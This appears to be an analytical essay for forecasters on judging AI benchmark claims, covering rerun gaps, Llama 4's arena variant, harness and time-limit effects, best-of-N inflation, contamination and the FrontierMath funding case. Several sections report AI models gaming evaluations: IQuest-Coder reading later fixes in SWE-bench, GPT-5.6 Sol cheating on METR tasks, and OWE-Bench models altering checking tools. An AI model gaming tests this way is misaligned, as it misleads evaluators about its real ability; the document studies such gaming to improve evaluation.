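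An independent rerun is sometimes less accurate than the lab's own score. Many outside testers use open models through hosting companies, which can cut answers short or pass on settings incorrectly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Hosts tend to handle new models worse than established ones, so an independent score from the first days after a release may be too low. A forecaster should check which host the tester used before blaming the developer for the gap.

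### Checking the Kimi K2 claim

A widely repeated example of exaggeration involves Humanity's Last Exam, a set of thousands of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. MindStudio's *What Is the Humanities Last Exam Benchmark?* claims that Moonshot AI reported a score of about 50% for Kimi K2, while independent testers found 29.4%. MindStudio sells access to more than 200 AI models and recommends its own product for comparing them. The article does not name the testers or mention that a model can take the exam with or without tools such as web search.

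Judging by Moonshot's own figures, the comparison seems to mix scores with and without tools. NVIDIA, which also offers the later model Kimi K2.5, lists that model's scores on the full exam as 30.1% without tools and 50.2% with them. If the claim is really about K2.5, the 50% is the score with tools and the 29.4% is probably a rerun without them, so the like-for-like gap would be 0.7 points instead of about 21. The numbers fit closely, but this isn't certain because MindStudio does not identify the test. MindStudio's *What Is Benchmark Gaming in AI?* repeats the claim and lists tool use and contamination as possible explanations.

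Moonshot AI reported a score of 44.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking with tools, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) reported 22.3% without them. A reader who saw only the two percentages might again make the mistake of concluding that the independent test had failed to reproduce half the lab's score.

Scores also depend on whether the tester includes questions with images. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports scores without tools of 31.5% on the text questions and 21.3% on those with images, so a tester who leaves out the image questions will get a higher score than one who runs the full exam. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes many rankings for mixing full-exam and text-only scores.

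Errors like this could also inflate the average excess of reported scores over reruns in a large dataset. If ten of Donahue's 194 pairs had wrongly matched a score obtained with tools to one obtained without them, and each mismatch added 20 points to that pair's excess, the average would rise by about one point. There is no evidence that this happened, and the project's checks may have caught any such mismatches.

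### Results from little-known developers

Both comparisons mainly cover developers that independent evaluators already find interesting. Epoch AI, for example, prioritizes leading models from the main labs. A forecaster who hears a surprising claim from an unknown developer therefore has to rely on individual cases.

In February 2026, a system by Johan Land, a little-known developer, led the ranking on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize verified the system's score of 72.9%, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the result because Land was little known. However, Land built the system on top of large labs' models, so the case does not show that an unknown developer can train a leading model alone.

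In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. It was a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Outsiders could not reproduce the scores he claimed with the model he released.

The coding model IQuest-Coder is harder to classify because it did get its reported score, but the score did not measure its skill at repairing software. The model beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment contained the software's complete history, including later fixes, and The Decoder reports that the model had been reading those fixes.

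Three cases are too few to show how often unknown developers' claims hold up, especially as people remember the dramatic ones. Land's result was more credible than Shumer's because the organisation that ran the benchmark had confirmed it. A forecaster who ignored who the developers were and waited for that kind of confirmation would have judged both claims correctly.

### What a lab's name and country predict

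Knowing which large lab reported a score currently does little to help a forecaster predict how accurate it is. The seven self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond differed from the independent reruns by −0.2 to 2.8 points, and the uncertainty is too large to rank the labs by accuracy.

Gaps also vary widely within one lab. Anthropic's score on GPQA Diamond was ten points above the independent result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 1.7 points above it for Opus 4.1. An independent run roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 score on the same benchmark, but a run of its earlier model o3 on FrontierMath scored far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The type of benchmark and the test settings therefore tell a forecaster more about the likely gap for a new score than the developer's name does.

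A lab's country is no better a guide. Donahue found no significant difference between US and Chinese labs, though one page gives the p-value as 0.29 and another as 0.13. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were the same. Both figures are too high to establish a difference, but a small one could have gone undetected. In the GPQA Diamond table, the two Chinese models included in the average, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, had the smallest gaps. SPAR gives the example of another Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on that test according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis.

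Chinese labs' models can look stronger in the labs' own reports than in independent evaluations. Live in the Future reports that DeepSeek's model was about two months behind the leading US models on benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on a set CAISI chose in advance. The site concludes that self-reported benchmarks exaggerate how close Chinese AI is by a factor of four. But the two estimates use different benchmarks, so DeepSeek's scores could all be accurate. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or CAISI's set may have contained tasks the model was unusually bad at. Rerunning DeepSeek's chosen tests would not reveal either problem.

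The benchmarks Moonshot chose to report for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rank the model roughly where an outside index does. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted K3's wins on 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis's index placed K3 third, behind Fable 5 and Sol. The two rankings differ mainly on Sol, which K3 narrowly beat on Moonshot's selection.

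### When a matching rerun still misleads

An independent rerun usually puts the same questions to the same model, so it can't show whether the model had already seen the answers. Suppose a model can work out 70% of the answers on a test and has memorised another 10% from its training data. The developer and an outsider both get 80%, so the gap between their scores is zero, but both scores overstate the model's accuracy on new questions by ten points. SPAR acknowledges that its comparison cannot detect training on test questions, and the GPQA Diamond comparison has the same limitation.

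Web access during a test creates a similar problem. Moonshot AI blocked Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, when it gave Kimi K2 Thinking the exam with tools, because the model might have found test material there. Without the block, the score rose from 44.9% to 51.3%. Moonshot headlined the lower score, which is a good sign about this result. If it had headlined the higher one, an outsider who reran the exam without the block would probably have got a similar score, and the agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

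IQuest-Coder shows that the test environment can have the same effect. Rerunning the benchmark with the same faulty files would probably have reproduced the score.

A held-out test can expose these problems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that researchers have documented contamination across widely used benchmarks. They recommend that organisations outside the leading labs run tests with new questions every month and maintain private question sets under strict access controls. As with OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a sharp fall in scores on new questions is hard to interpret unless testers know the questions are no harder than the old ones. Testers can check this by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

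## How to examine the way a score was produced

When an outsider's rerun matches a lab's score, the score is reproducible, but a forecaster still needs to know what it measures. That depends on which model was tested, what software and budget it had, how many tries came before the published one, and whether the model cheated or had already seen the questions. The forecaster also needs to know whether the model's lead is larger than chance would produce. They can investigate all of this without considering the lab's reputation. Even a score that passes every check can mislead if the test contains errors.

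### The model that took the test

Labs sometimes test one version of a model and release another. Warning signs include words such as "experimental" or "internal" beside a score, or a model identifier in the results that differs from the one customers use. The score may be accurate, but it applies to a system that nobody outside the lab can try.

In April 2025, Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *llama 4*. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to calculate chess-style ratings. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, 1417 put Maverick ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that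 the arena version was not the one Meta had released.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers, which were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena also said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The model fell from second place to fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

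That rank probably makes Maverick look worse than it was, because score differences between models were often marginal and some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. But anyone who took 1417 as the rating of the model they could download was badly misled, even though the announcement included the word "experimental".

People at Meta later gave different accounts. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up. As he was leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't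 tell a researcher like me what to do*, so his knowledge may be second-hand.

A lab can choose a different version of a model for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 70 and 75. If a table lists 80 and 75 under one name, it shows a pair of scores that neither version achieved. A forecaster should therefore check which version produced each score.

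### The harness and the budget

Two scores are comparable only if the models had similar software and resources. A footnote or an appendix usually lists the harness, tools, reasoning effort and time limit.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management. Which figure to use depends on the question:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How do Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol compare under the same conditions? | 62.7% against 7.8% |
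| What can Astra do with OpenAI's own context management? | 99.9% |
| Which score belongs on a trend line of standard-harness results? | 62.7% |
| How much did the change of harness add to Astra's best score? | 37.2 points |
| How far ahead of Sol is Astra when both use OpenAI's features? | Neither score can answer this |

To answer the last question, someone would have to run Sol on the same games with the same features. Sol would probably score well above 7.8%, since similar settings nearly tripled its score on the public games. A forecasting question about the best score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to specify which harness counts. The 99.9% score also leaves almost no room for improvement, so only the standard harness can show how much better the next model is.

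A score can also depend on how the harness reads a model's answers. Artificial Analysis originally rejected some multiple-choice answers from the Llama 4 models because of their wording. When it began accepting answers such as "The best answer is A", the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on its index and Maverick rose from 49 to 50, The Decoder reports. The gap between them fell from 13 points to seven, although neither model had changed.

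Giving models more time can even change which one comes first. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. The researchers' company, Mercor, recruited experts to write the tasks. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. Models normally get four to 18 hours per task, but the researchers also ran six of them with shorter limits.

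| Share of the normal time limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| 1/16 | 21.1% | 14.3% |
| 1/8 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| 1/4 | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| 1/2 | 38.6% | 43.5% |
| Full | 44.2% | 54.6% |

Astra does better under short time limits and Fable 5.2 under long ones, so a lab could truthfully claim first place for either model by choosing the limit. Which model appears to use fewer resources also depends on the unit. At the full limit, Fable 5.2 used about 211 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt and Astra used 89 million, but Astra's attempts cost more, at $235 on average compared with $105.

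A time limit can affect a score even if the model never reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher, although 38 of its 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four. Opus had paced itself according to the deadline. A forecaster therefore needs to know the limit the model was given as well as the time it used.

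### The number of versions and attempts

Picking the best of several versions inflates a score, just as picking the best of several prompts does, because the highest score partly reflects luck as well as quality. To judge how inflated a score is, a forecaster needs to know how many versions the lab tried, whether it chose among them using the same test, and whether the score is an average or a maximum.

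Suppose a lab has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1300, and the ranking measures each one with a standard error of 10 points. Any single reading has a 93.3% chance of being no more than 15 points too high. The chance that all ten stay within that limit is $0.933^{10}$, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best of the ten reads more than 15 points too high. The average is similar:

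$$E[\text{best reading}] = 1300 + 1.54 \times 10 \approx 1315$$

The 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Other numbers of variants have other multipliers:

| Equally good variants tested | Multiplier | Expected excess if the error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
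| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The first few variants add most of the excess. Reducing the error helps more than limiting the number of variants, because the excess shrinks in proportion to the error.

The row for 27 variants is based on Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted those variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the ranking that used records of about two million votes. They also counted ten private variants from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the ranking. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they didn't release, and the researchers could not see them, so it is unknown how much of Maverick's score of 1417 came from picking the highest score.

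Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Two identical copies of a model scored 17 points apart, about the gap chance would produce. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that their error margins, around 20 points each way, overlap. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance gaps like this one.

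The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in a simulation, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that neither figure describes the real ranking because the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which, by the multipliers above, fits a standard error of about five points per variant. If the Cohere copies' margins are 95% intervals, their standard error was about 11 points, and choosing the best of 50 variants with that error would add about 25 points. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant has when the provider chooses.

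LMArena also argues that the excess fades as people vote on the released model. If the chosen variant's score is 15 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 fresh votes should cut the excess to about 7.5. For providers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. A forecaster can do something similar with any ranking by waiting a few weeks before using a new model's score. However, fresh votes only help if people are voting on the released model, which they weren't with Llama 4.

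Some of the gain from testing many variants is real. If the variants' true ratings and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 22 points above the typical variant, and about 11 of those points will be real. LMArena says that helping providers find their best models is good. In its first reply to the paper, LMArena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. Willison objected that a provider could still submit dozens of models and release whichever scored highest, which encourages providers to build for the ranking.

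Repeated attempts can also make a comparison misleading if one model is scored on its best attempts and another on its average. Each model in OWE-Bench made eight attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.6%, but it scored 58.4% when Cole and colleagues counted only its best attempt at each task. Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% and scored 68.3% on its best attempts. Comparing Opus's best attempts with Fable's average would put Opus almost four points ahead, although it is 13 points behind when both are scored on their averages and about 10 points behind when both are scored on their best attempts.

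A best-of-eight score shows what a model can sometimes do. But the benchmark's grader picked the best attempts after seeing the hidden results, and a user usually has no such grader. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could test this, a random attempt scored 25.8% on average. Choosing the attempt that did best on the cases visible to the model raised the average to 32.2%, and choosing by the hidden results raised it to 38.0%. A user who can test the model's work can therefore expect about half of the best-of-eight gain.

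### Cheating during the test

A model can sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, as IQuest-Coder did when it read later fixes in the software's history. The higher score won't carry over to work where the shortcut doesn't exist. A forecaster should look for evidence that someone read the transcripts and a statement of how the testers scored attempts that involved cheating. These checks matter most for long tasks with access to files and tools, which give a model many opportunities to cheat.

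METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much scoring can matter. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so this model's horizon could be less than a day, exactly a day or more than a day. The same choice about how to count cheating applies at every task length.

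The 11.3-hour figure is the best guide to what Sol did honestly in the test, but it could understate Sol's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. The 71-hour figure, which excludes the attempts where Sol cheated, would be fair if those attempts would otherwise have gone like the rest. That is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck, because most of the excluded attempts would then have been failures. The figure of over 270 hours counts work Sol did not do, so it is a poor estimate of useful ability.

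The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four doublings. If time horizons doubled every six months, a forecaster who picked the wrong figure would be off by over two years of progress. Someone adding Sol to a trend line should treat cheating the same way as for the earlier models, and should show how the forecast changes under the other treatments.

Cheating made almost no difference to scores in OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 attempts and checked each reported case by hand. In 38 attempts, or 1.3%, the model had tried to exploit the test. The researchers removed the points that eight of these had earned, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. One likely reason is that the grader ran separately from the model's workspace and used its own copy of the checking code. When one model altered the checking tools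 in its workspace, its score did not rise.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model can score higher on familiar questions because they were in its training data, which is called contamination, or because it tunes its work during the test to the examples it can see. Either way, the score drops on new cases. A forecaster should check whether the questions are public, whether they are older than the model, and whether the model was also scored on a hidden set. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tests that generate new questions as they run.

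The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, come from public code, so models may have seen them during training. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* that the test does not address this possible contamination and that 46% of its 500 tasks come from one project, Django. They tested models that other developers had trained on examples of this kind of repair work. If that training had improved general coding skill, the models should also have become better at writing, completing and repairing other parts of Django, but they showed limited or no improvement. The models were fairly small and had no tools, so the largest models may behave differently. Still, the result shows that a higher score on one coding test can reflect practice at that kind of test.

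Singh and colleagues found a similar effect with data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not apply to human votes.

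OWE-Bench directly measures the gap between a model's scores on visible and hidden cases. A model can test its solution on the visible cases while it works. The researchers then score the final solution on both sets with the same formula. In one task, the model writes programs that turn drawings of machine parts into 3D designs. It has examples to practise on, but its score depends on parts it has never seen.

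Across the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, every model scored higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. For 13 of the 14 models, the gap was between 10.0 and 21.9 points, with a median of 16.7. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it was 35.1 points, with a 95% interval from 21.6 to 49.1. In two of the three tasks that involved designing parts, Argon ranked first on the provided cases but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones.

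Even so, the two sets of scores ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Argon would have been fifth instead of eighth, and three closely matched models behind Fable 5.2 changed places, but Fable 5.2 was first in both rankings.

An error that shifts every model's score by the same amount makes the scores wrong but leaves their order right. If two models really score 50% and 30%, and visible cases add 17 points to each, their published scores will be 67% and 47%, still 20 points apart. The order changes only if the weaker model's gain exceeds the stronger model's by at least the real lead. Among the 13 models, the largest gain from visible cases was about 12 points bigger than the smallest, while hidden scores on the full leaderboard ranged from 1.1% to 54.6%, so few pairs were close enough to swap places.

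This matters for forecasting because some questions are about how models rank and others are about how high they score. Scores on the visible cases would have been a good guide to which model would lead OWE-Bench, but not to whether any model had passed 60%, since the three strongest averaged 64% on the visible cases and 48% on the hidden ones. A forecaster also shouldn't assume that the next model's gap between visible and hidden scores will be typical, because Argon's was about twice the median.

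Cole and colleagues warn that a gap between scores on visible and hidden cases does not prove that a model has overfitted, or tuned its work too closely to the cases it could see. The hidden cases may be harder, and in two tasks the researchers deliberately took them from a different setting. Without those two tasks, the average gap falls from 17.6 points to 12.3, but Argon's is still 31.9. The researchers suggest that some models might fit visible tests so closely because their training rewards passing them, but they have not tested this.

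### The lead compared with chance error

For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

A score of 80% with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If two models both score around 80% and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a lead of less than five points could be chance.

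Two models that take the same test tend to fail the same tasks, so their errors are related. A forecaster can better judge whether one model's lead is real by counting the tasks that only one of them solved. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a lead of three percentage points. If A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 15, the standard error of the lead is about 1.3 points, and A is probably better. If A alone solved 80 and B alone solved 65, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the same lead could be luck. Forecasters need results for each task to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to favour benchmarks that publish them.

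The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. This is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, where about 230 tasks come from Django and a model that knows Django well has an advantage on many of them. The true uncertainty about software repair in general is therefore larger than 1.8 points. Shibaev and colleagues note that people who report scores on this test commonly give no uncertainty.

A benchmark with few tasks can look more precise than it is when each model makes many attempts. OWE-Bench has 26 tasks, and the 95% intervals are 46.2% to 63.0% for Fable 5.2 and 36.5% to 51.9% for Astra. Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, as these do. When Cole and colleagues compared the two task by task, Fable 5.2 led by 10.4 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 17.1. Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are within three points of each other, so their order is much less certain. Running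 each model more than eight times would do little to narrow the intervals, because scores vary far more between tasks than between attempts.

### Which checks to do first

A forecaster with only a few minutes should start with the checks that need only the published scores and footnotes. Reading transcripts can wait, unless the score comes from long tasks with tools and is much higher than expected.

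1. Check that both models had the same harness, tools and budget. If they didn't, look for a matching pair of scores before comparing them.
2. Work out the chance error from the score and the number of tasks. If the lead is less than about three times one model's standard error, treat the order as uncertain unless task-by-task results settle it.
3. Match the name of the tested version to the released one, separately for each benchmark.
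4. Find out whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts, and how many versions the lab tried. If it chose the best, expect a lower score next time.
5. Look for a result on hidden or new questions. If there is none, rely on the score more for order than for level.
6. Look for an audit of the transcripts and a statement of how cheating affected the score. If different treatments give very different results, use the whole range.

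## Who built the test, who ran it and who paid

A forecaster who has checked the harness, the budget and the number of attempts can still be misled if the questions are faulty or the tester had a stake in the result. Forecasters often wait for a score from a trusted evaluator such as Epoch AI, METR or ARC Prize, but evaluators make mistakes, and some take money from the labs they test. Accepting their scores without reading how they were produced means relying on reputation, as reviewers did with famous authors.

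### OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had run the test itself, on a version of o3 that it had not released.

On the same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed this out and complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email each other about the problems, so they had reason to think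 no AI company would see their work.

Epoch AI reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising and whose solutions it would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

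Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented disclosure and that "we should have negotiated harder". Epoch AI later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. It told some but not others, so the contract only partly explains the secrecy.

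Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". Several readers objected that this agreement would still have let OpenAI use the problems to compare versions of a model during development. If OpenAI had chosen the best of ten equally good versions on the 180 problems it used, luck could have raised the published score by up to about five points. The gain would be smaller if the versions tended to solve the same problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose a version this way.

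Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he personally believed the 25% score but that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete".

### The lower score in April

Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. The released version of o3 scored about 10%. A gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is less than four points.

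The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list three possible reasons why OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3 differ. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation. It also tested o3 on 180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later version.

The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for use in products and that every released setting used less computation than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports a similar explanation from OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, who said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark scores might differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released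 o3 did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests than the December version had, which supports this account.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 stayed in the benchmark and the December model would have failed every problem added later, it would still have solved about 16% of the larger set. Epoch AI had left ten public problems out of its test. If the model had solved all ten, excluding them would lower the figure to 12%. Both figures are above 10%, even though the assumption about the new problems is extreme.

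Nobody outside OpenAI has tested the December version on FrontierMath, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap came from the model, the harness or the computing budget. The 25% score may have been right for the system OpenAI tested, but a forecaster who expected the same score from the o3 that customers would get was wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

### Whether access to the problems helped

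Epoch AI withheld some solutions from OpenAI, which allows a partial test of whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. If it did, OpenAI's models should do better on problems whose solutions the company has than on the others. No such comparison exists for the December run, but Epoch AI has made it for two later models.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others. In Tier 4, which contains research-level problems, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it did not have. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

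These comparisons are reassuring but imprecise. For Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% interval for the advantage runs from −5 to 25 points, which is consistent with no effect or a large one. OpenAI also had the text of all the problems in those tiers, so its staff could in principle have solved the 53 themselves. Tier 4 is a cleaner test because Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the answers for 20 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports that, across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of those 20 problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI had. Access does not seem to have helped either model much on the hardest problems.

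The case raises a separate question about whether Epoch AI can be trusted to test its own funder. Three results show how the roles can be split:

| Result | Ran the test | Paid for the questions | Paid for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, just over 25% (December 2024) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| o3, about 10% (April 2025) | Epoch AI | OpenAI | No outside payment stated |
| Grok 4, 2% on Tier 4 (July 2025) | Epoch AI | OpenAI | xAI |

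Epoch AI, which OpenAI funded, published a score for an OpenAI model that was less than half of what OpenAI had announced. An evaluator whose main aim was to please OpenAI would probably not have done that. xAI also paid Epoch AI and did not get a flattering score. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and publishes all results.

The Grok 4 result has a different weakness. Connection errors spoiled eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked these as wrong because it was short of time. The model got one problem right. If it had solved all eight, which is unlikely, its score would have been 19%. An honest evaluator can still publish an unreliable score, and forecasters would have found this problem by reading the notes on the run rather than by checking who paid for it.

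### What medicine knows about interested sources

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, so medical researchers have long studied how funding affects results and how doctors react to it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions more often than other trials. Internal documents made public through lawsuits showed that this was partly because companies had selectively reported favourable results and reinterpreted others to suit their drugs.

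Doctors could respond by trusting trials funded by drug companies less. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether they do in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They gave 269 specialists in internal medicine short summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as randomisation, sample size, dropout and length of follow-up. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named no funder.

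The doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But NEJM Clinician reports that the doctors had less confidence in company-funded trials, even large, well-designed ones, and trusted NIH-funded trials most.

Two later experiments did not find this effect:

| Experiment | Readers | Material | Knew the study was about funding | Change in confidence or credibility when a company funder was named |
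|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 internists | Invented trials of three drugs | Yes | Lower |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | 75 real trials | No | 0.2 points higher out of 10 (95% interval: 0.6 lower to 1.0 higher) |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 393 Dutch psychiatrists | One invented trial | No | 0.12 points lower out of 10 (0.47 lower to 0.28 higher) |

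NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the internists had been told the study's purpose, which may explain some of the difference. Knowing it would have drawn their attention to the funding line and perhaps encouraged them to look sceptical. The French experiment was designed to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a modest drop in confidence. When its summaries also listed the researchers' financial ties, confidence was 0.4 points lower, but this too could be due to chance.

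In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked the Dutch psychiatrists afterwards whether a drug company can influence study results, and their average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. Yet those who agreed strongly did not trust the funded trial any less. Forecasters who say they discount labs' claims might also fail to do so in practice. The best evidence would be how much their forecasts change when a claim comes from a lab.

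The psychiatrists found the trial less credible when the new drug did well, rating it 4.29 when the drug beat an existing one and 5.10 when it was no better and had worse side effects. The gap was the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial. It would have made more sense to be most suspicious when a company's trial favoured its own drug and least suspicious when the trial went against the drug, because the company had no reason to invent a disappointing result.

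### Discounting a study with sound methods

Kesselheim and colleagues thought the internists had discounted industry-funded trials too heavily. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". That is sensible if readers can see everything that matters about the methods, but they usually can't. Scientific American's *Doctors versus Big Pharma* allows for this by saying that doctors marked down industry research of the same "apparent" quality.

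Suppose a company runs five good trials of a drug that doesn't work. Each has a 2.5% probability of appearing to show a benefit by chance, so the probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.975^5$, or about 12%. If the company publishes only that one, readers see a properly randomised trial with nothing wrong in it. It misleads them because they never hear about the other four. The funder's name is a clue that such unpublished trials might exist, since a public funder with no stake in the drug has less reason to hide them.

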